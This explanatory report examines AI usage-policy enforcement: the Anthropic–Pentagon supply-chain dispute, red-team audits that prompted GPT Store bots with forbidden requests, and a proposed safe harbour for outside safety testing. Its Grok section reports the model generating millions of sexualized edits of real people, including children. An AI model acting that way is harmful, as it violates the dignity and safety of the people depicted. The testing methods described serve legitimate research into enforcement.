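The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or for weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. If so, the restrictions would have had little practical effect on the department. It mainly objected to a supplier deciding which lawful military operations its product may support. It also feared that Anthropic could build further restrictions into the model.

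The two sides still describe the restrictions differently. In November Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description sounds closer to Anthropic's general rules on weapons than to the two restrictions it says it kept. Michael may have been describing older terms, or the department may have read the remaining restrictions more broadly than Anthropic intended.

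#### The government's response

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. Formal designations followed in March under two laws that let the Defense Department exclude suppliers it considers a security risk. The government also barred defence contractors from all business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts.

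| Measure | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Order for all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | A California court blocked it permanently in August |
| Ban on defence contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic | The same court blocked it |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a defence procurement law | The same court struck it down |
| Exclusion from the department's systems and from contractors' work for it, under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | The federal appeals court in Washington upheld it in September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

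The practical effect is still considerable. The department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days, and contractors may not use Claude in work for the department. National Law Review points out that it is unclear whether this restriction covers accounting or personnel tools that only indirectly support a defence contract, so some firms may drop Claude entirely. Anthropic claims the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

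#### Why two courts disagreed

Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the main measures on March 26, as reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. She ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The designation she reviewed was based on a law that defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Lin held that a company openly enforcing the terms of its contract does not fit that definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech.

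Lin did not believe the department feared sabotage, because it kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) quotes her remark that national security is "not a blank check" for retaliating against critics. But she did not require the department to buy Claude, and *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that the department could still choose another supplier.

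The appeals court in Washington had already refused in April to suspend the second designation. It weighed the financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the government.

The second law is broader and covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic may have "noble intentions" but concluded that only its actions matter. The majority also found that the department had not retaliated against Anthropic for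 its public advocacy for AI safety. It said the department excluded the company over the contract terms and had continued to seek its business even after it published articles calling for limits on AI.

Both courts relied on the department's continued dealings with Anthropic, but from different periods. Dealings before the dispute suggest the department did not object to Anthropic's public views, while dealings after the designation suggest it did not consider Claude a serious danger. Both inferences can be correct if the department wanted Claude, objected only to the contract terms, and used the designation to pressure the company.

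Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that "manipulate" should have a meaning close to the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that the government could otherwise designate any contractor whose lawful terms it disliked. According to National Law Review, a supplier could be a risk under the majority's reading because it can send software updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The dissent is more persuasive on the meaning of the law, since a definition that covers almost every software company does little to identify dangerous ones. The majority's stronger point is that the military needs to know its tools will work when it needs them.

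Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

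#### How OpenAI's agreement differed

Sam Altman announced OpenAI's agreement with the department on February 27, the same day the government acted against Anthropic. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI (2026) claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's.

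OpenAI relies more on control of the technology. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as those inside a weapon, and OpenAI operates and updates the safeguards. OpenAI argues that this lets it verify that the department respects the limits. Running a model only in the cloud makes it harder to build into a drone that has to work without a connection, but it would not by itself stop the department from using the model's answers to choose targets. The public also has no independent way to check what the classifiers catch.

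*Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that OpenAI also asked the department to offer the same terms to other companies and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. The appeals court's broad reading of "manipulate" could also apply to OpenAI if the department later objected to its safeguards, because OpenAI updates them and they can block requests, which changes what the product will do.

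## Outside tests of enforcement

Outsiders can check a company's enforcement by attempting a forbidden use. The model may refuse, or the company may remove a product, such as a chatbot in its store, or sanction the account. One outcome doesn't imply another. A stalker can keep a working account after the model refuses his requests, and a builder may publish a new chatbot after the company removes one from its store. Researchers mostly measure refusals because refusals are visible immediately.

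### Custom chatbots in OpenAI's store

Custom GPTs are chatbots that users build on ChatGPT by adding instructions, files or links to other services, without retraining the model. OpenAI offers them to other users in its GPT Store after automated and human review. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) tested bots from the store against three rules OpenAI had at the time, on romantic companionship, other people's privacy and academic dishonesty.

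The researchers searched the store with five keywords for each rule, such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework". They found 821 bots and could fully test 782. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each bot's title and description and had it write five direct requests for something forbidden, such as how to make a tool that monitors somebody's online activity without consent. GPT-4o then judged the bot's answers against a more detailed version of the rule, which the researchers had written because OpenAI's own wording was too brief. A bot failed if it gave even one forbidden answer.

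On this test, 459 bots (58.7 percent) broke the policy. The failure rate was 98.0 percent for romantic bots, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4 percent for those found with cybersecurity keywords. The overall figure depends on how many bots of each kind the searches returned, so it is not an estimate for the whole store. The figure for romantic bots may be too high. OpenAI's rule covered only bots "dedicated to" companionship, but the keyword "relationship" could also return bots that advise couples. A couples-advice bot that played along with a single flirtatious request would fail the test without clearly breaking the rule.

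Rodriguez and colleagues checked the automated judge against one person's labels for 40 answers, and it matched 39 of them (97.5 percent). That is accurate enough to support the result for romantic bots but not the one for cybersecurity. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1.5 percent of acceptable answers, about 7 percent of compliant bots would fail after five answers (1 − 0.985⁵), and 40 answers are too few to rule out an error rate that low. The researchers also tried requests disguised as fiction or role-play, but dropped them because human reviewers agreed on those answers barely more often than chance.

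To test whether the bots or the underlying model were at fault, the researchers sent 688 of the sets of requests to ordinary ChatGPT. In this group, 382 bots had failed, and GPT-4 failed on the same requests in 348 of those cases, or 91 percent. They concluded that most violations came from the base model and that customization tended to amplify them. This conclusion is convincing for requests for academic work, where one popular bot wrote a complete university essay although its builder advertised it only for searching and summarizing documents.

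The conclusion fits companionship less well, because that rule concerned a bot's purpose. ChatGPT did not break it by playing a romantic partner on request, but a builder who published a "girlfriend" bot did, even though the bot's words may have come from the base model. Some romantic bots also contained links that the base models did not produce, leading to outside services that advertised similar chatbots.

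Anyone repeating the audit would need different criteria. OpenAI still forbids academic dishonesty, but its current usage policy contains no ban on companionship bots.

### What OpenAI did when researchers reported bots

Rodriguez and colleagues emailed their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later OpenAI expressed interest and asked them to report each bot through a public form, which the researchers considered unworkable for so many bots. After two more weeks, seven of the reported bots were no longer in the store. The researchers don't say how many they reported, so the removal rate is unknown.

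OpenAI removed far more after a report by Shen, Shen and colleagues, described in their paper *GPTRACKER*. Between March and October 2024, they searched the store every two weeks for 10,000 common English words and collected 755,297 bots. Using an automated scoring system and human reviewers, they identified 2,051 whose names, descriptions or suggested opening questions openly broke OpenAI's rules. They reported the first 1,804 to OpenAI on September 11, and 1,316 of these (73 percent) were gone two weeks later.

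The 2,051 bots are 0.27 percent of those collected, compared with the 58.7 percent that failed in the other audit. Both figures can be right, because Shen and colleagues looked at what builders advertised across the store, while Rodriguez and colleagues searched where violations were likely and then asked the bots to misbehave. A builder can also hide a bot's purpose. Shen and colleagues found 446 bots that displayed links to malicious websites, some disguised as services such as trading platforms.

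The removals suggest that OpenAI acts on a clear list of violations, but all 1,804 bots had reached the store despite its review. The removals don't show what happened to the builders. Five builders recreated their bots after OpenAI removed the originals. The researchers tracked builders by account ID, so OpenAI had probably left those five accounts open. Neither team could see whether OpenAI had warned or suspended any other builders.

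### Later audits and the rules they leave out

Later audits have focused on privacy. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,286 custom GPTs and the data they send to outside services. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the study found many bots collect extensive personal data and that builders very often fail to disclose this properly. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) covers what commercial AI agents remember about their users. Neither paper tests whether a company stops customers from breaking its usage policy, and no large audit of agent directories appears to have done so.

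There is little evidence on the enforcement of rules against political campaigning. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) lists a bot called "Anti-Communist GPT" as a violation because of its political topic. But OpenAI forbids campaigning and lobbying, and a bot can express a political opinion without doing either. To check for a violation, a tester would have to ask the bot for something like a leaflet supporting a named candidate.

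Professional advice is even harder to test. Shen and colleagues left out legal, financial and health advice because OpenAI's guidance on it had become unclear, and Rodriguez and colleagues wrote that they would need experts to judge such answers. OpenAI's current rule is also hard to test because it depends on whether a licensed professional is involved, and a tester can't tell from a chatbot's legal advice whether a lawyer helped design the tool.

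Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that rates media for families, more recently tested Grok, xAI's chatbot. It found that teenagers could easily reach companions designed for erotic role-play, and that Grok produced harmful content with its "Kids Mode" switched on. The test covered the product's safeguards, so it doesn't show whether xAI acts against users who break its rules.

### Models that anyone can download

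When a company releases a model for download, it has only the licence to rely on, and the licence's restrictions often disappear before the model reaches an app's users. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences across 1.6 million models on Hugging Face and 140,000 software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In 35.5 percent of the links from a model to an app, the app's developer had replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

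For example, a model's licence might forbid surveillance, and a developer might build the model into an app whose licence allows any use. The developer may still be bound by the original terms, but a firm that reads only the app's licence would not know about them. A missing restriction does not mean the model is being misused, however, because the firm might only use the app to sort recipes. Misuse can also happen when the restrictions are intact, if a firm reads them and ignores them.

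Licences also loosen as developers modify one another's models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about 2 million models on Hugging Face, describes a general shift from restrictive and commercial licences to more permissive ones. Many models had no restrictions on use to begin with. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) reports that 12.1 percent of models have Responsible AI Licenses, which forbid listed uses, while 61.5 percent have ordinary open-source licences.

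No large AI company appears to have publicly enforced the use restrictions in such a licence against a user. In the nearest known case, the hosting platform Hugging Face removed two models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023. According to Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), the platform's staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence in a public takedown decision, and the company later said the request came from the rightsholder. That takedown removed the model from one website but could not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

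### Grok's images as a natural test

At the end of December 2025, many users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people to make them appear undressed or in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them, which they can't do with private conversations.

The rules of SpaceXSI, then called xAI, already covered much of this. They forbade sexualizing children, violating people's privacy and depicting their likenesses "in a pornographic manner". A picture of a stranger in a bikini could violate her privacy but might not count as pornographic. The current policy removes that doubt by listing "undressing or nudifying real persons" as a violation.

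The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made between December 29 and January 9, as reported in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in that period. The New York Times (2026) estimated more conservatively that at least 41 percent of posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualized images of women. CCDH's estimate is higher partly because it also includes men and children.

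Neither total is a count of violations. CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the prompts and did not determine whether people had consented, according to Particle News' *Report says Grok flooded X with 3 million sexualized images*. Some users may have altered pictures of themselves. CCDH's estimate of 23,338 images of children is closer to a count of violations, because consent makes no difference for those images. The estimate corresponds to about 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Software can also misjudge a person's age.

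xAI tightened the product in steps. On January 2, Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported sexualized images of minors, which later disappeared from X. About a week later X limited the image feature to paying users, which did nothing to stop those who paid. On January 14, xAI announced that it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for paying users too, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The separate Grok app reportedly still allowed such edits. CCDH also found 29 percent of the sexualized images of minors still publicly accessible on January 15, Particle News reported.

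So the model had complied on a huge scale, and xAI took 12 days from the first of these reports to block the edits on X. The outside counts don't show whether xAI suspended the users who had asked for the images. Suspensions alone would have been a weak remedy. The usage policy makes the customer responsible, but xAI controlled both the model that made the images and the website that published them, so it could stop far more of them by changing the product.

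Governments reacted quickly. The New York Times reported investigations in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, the first countries to do so, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, warned, "If X cannot control Grok, we will." An American official replied that "nothing is off the table" if Britain banned X. xAI announced its broader restriction within days of the first national blocks, so outside pressure probably contributed to the decision, though the timing doesn't prove it.

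### Why outsiders run so few tests

The usage policies discourage outside safety testing. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards, and Anthropic forbids jailbreaks without prior authorization. OpenAI does allow customers to evaluate and benchmark its models, so a researcher can measure how well ChatGPT solves equations but may need to be invited to test whether it helps a stalker. Repeating the GPT Store audit would probably break OpenAI's current policy, even without jailbreaks.

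Researchers who test AI systems from outside can lose their accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist without warning for showing that its image generator plagiarized existing pictures, which cost the artist hundreds of dollars. Longpre and colleagues also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. The fear of a ban may have a wider effect than the bans themselves. According to the paper, it leads researchers to study less sensitive risks, delay their findings or share them only with close contacts. Many test downloadable models such as Meta's Llama, because no company can close their account. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who chose to do such research,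 so it leaves out anyone whom the fear stopped altogether.

Technical limits can slow or block outside tests. OpenAI offered no API for custom GPTs, so Rodriguez and colleagues had to automate a web browser and could send only 50 messages every three hours. At that rate, 3,910 requests (782 × 5) take nearly ten days on one account. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) describes anti-scraping measures in the GPT Store that defeated standard tools. X blocked a study of sexualized images on its site altogether, according to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, published by the research group AlgorithmWatch.

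The most basic obstacle is that customers' conversations are private. Researchers can see how a model answers their own requests, but not what other people ask or what the company does about it. They can learn little even from their own accounts, because when one stays open after a violation, the company may have missed the violation, seen it and let it pass, or decided to wait for another.

### A safe harbour for researchers

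Longpre and colleagues propose two voluntary commitments. One is a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. The rules would require them to respect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, typically 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, as Anthropic and Meta were under their 2024 policies. The promise would cover civil claims but not criminal prosecution, so researchers would still need governments to protect them when they test for some illegal images.

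A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could approve projects in advance and issue access keys, and would answer for any misuse of them. Alternatively, a company could offer independently reviewed appeals and restore accounts it had suspended over legitimate research. OpenAI partly accepted the idea after reading an early draft and extended its existing protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues thought the scope remained unclear.

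Companies have good reason to be cautious about protecting researchers. Criminals would soon claim to be researchers, and their requests can look just like a researcher's. Checking each claim takes staff time, and a published jailbreak helps other people misuse the model until the company fixes it. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection would depend on a person's conduct, which the company or a court could examine afterwards, so criminals would gain nothing from it.

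That answer works for most rules in a usage policy. If someone falsely claims to be studying fake reviews, the company can ban them later and little harm will have been done. It doesn't work for biological weapons, because the company can't take back dangerous information once the model has given it out. A sensible compromise would be to require advance approval for tests involving severe harm and to protect everyone else who follows the published rules. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing doesn't distinguish between these two groups.

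### How to measure the enforcement rate

Researchers with a safe harbour could estimate the enforcement rate, the share of violations that lead to a sanction. The company would have to agree in advance, but its enforcement staff must not know which accounts belong to the study. A university could hold the list. The study would need three parts:

| Part | What the researchers do | What they learn |
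|---|---|---|
| Planted violations | Open accounts and break chosen rules repeatedly over 90 days, without harming anyone | How often the company sanctions each kind of violation, and how quickly |
| Lawful lookalikes | Open similar accounts that make legitimate requests on the same subjects | How often it punishes innocent customers |
| Real conversations | Have independent reviewers read a random sample inside the company, with names removed | How common each kind of violation is |

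The researchers would record refusals, product removals and sanctions separately for the planted violations. Otherwise, a company whose model refuses nearly everything could appear lax because it bans few people.

Suppose 100 accounts write fake product reviews that the researchers never post, and another 100 write phishing emails addressed only to the research team. The company sanctions 10 of the first group and 60 of the second. The simple average is 35 percent, but if fake reviews make up 80 percent of these two kinds of violation in the real conversations, the enforcement rate for the pair is 20 percent (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60). If that 80 percent is exact, the 95 percent interval runs from about 15 to 25 percent. To measure the rate, outsiders therefore need to know what real customers do as well as how the company treats test accounts.

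The planted accounts would not behave exactly like real ones. New accounts that break rules constantly may be easier to catch than long-standing accounts that break them occasionally, so the study could overestimate enforcement. The researchers could reduce this bias by using accounts of different ages and varying how often they break the rules. They could not use the method for child abuse images, which are illegal to create even for a test. For the rules on child abuse images and weapons, the company would have to let an authorized body examine its detection systems and past cases.
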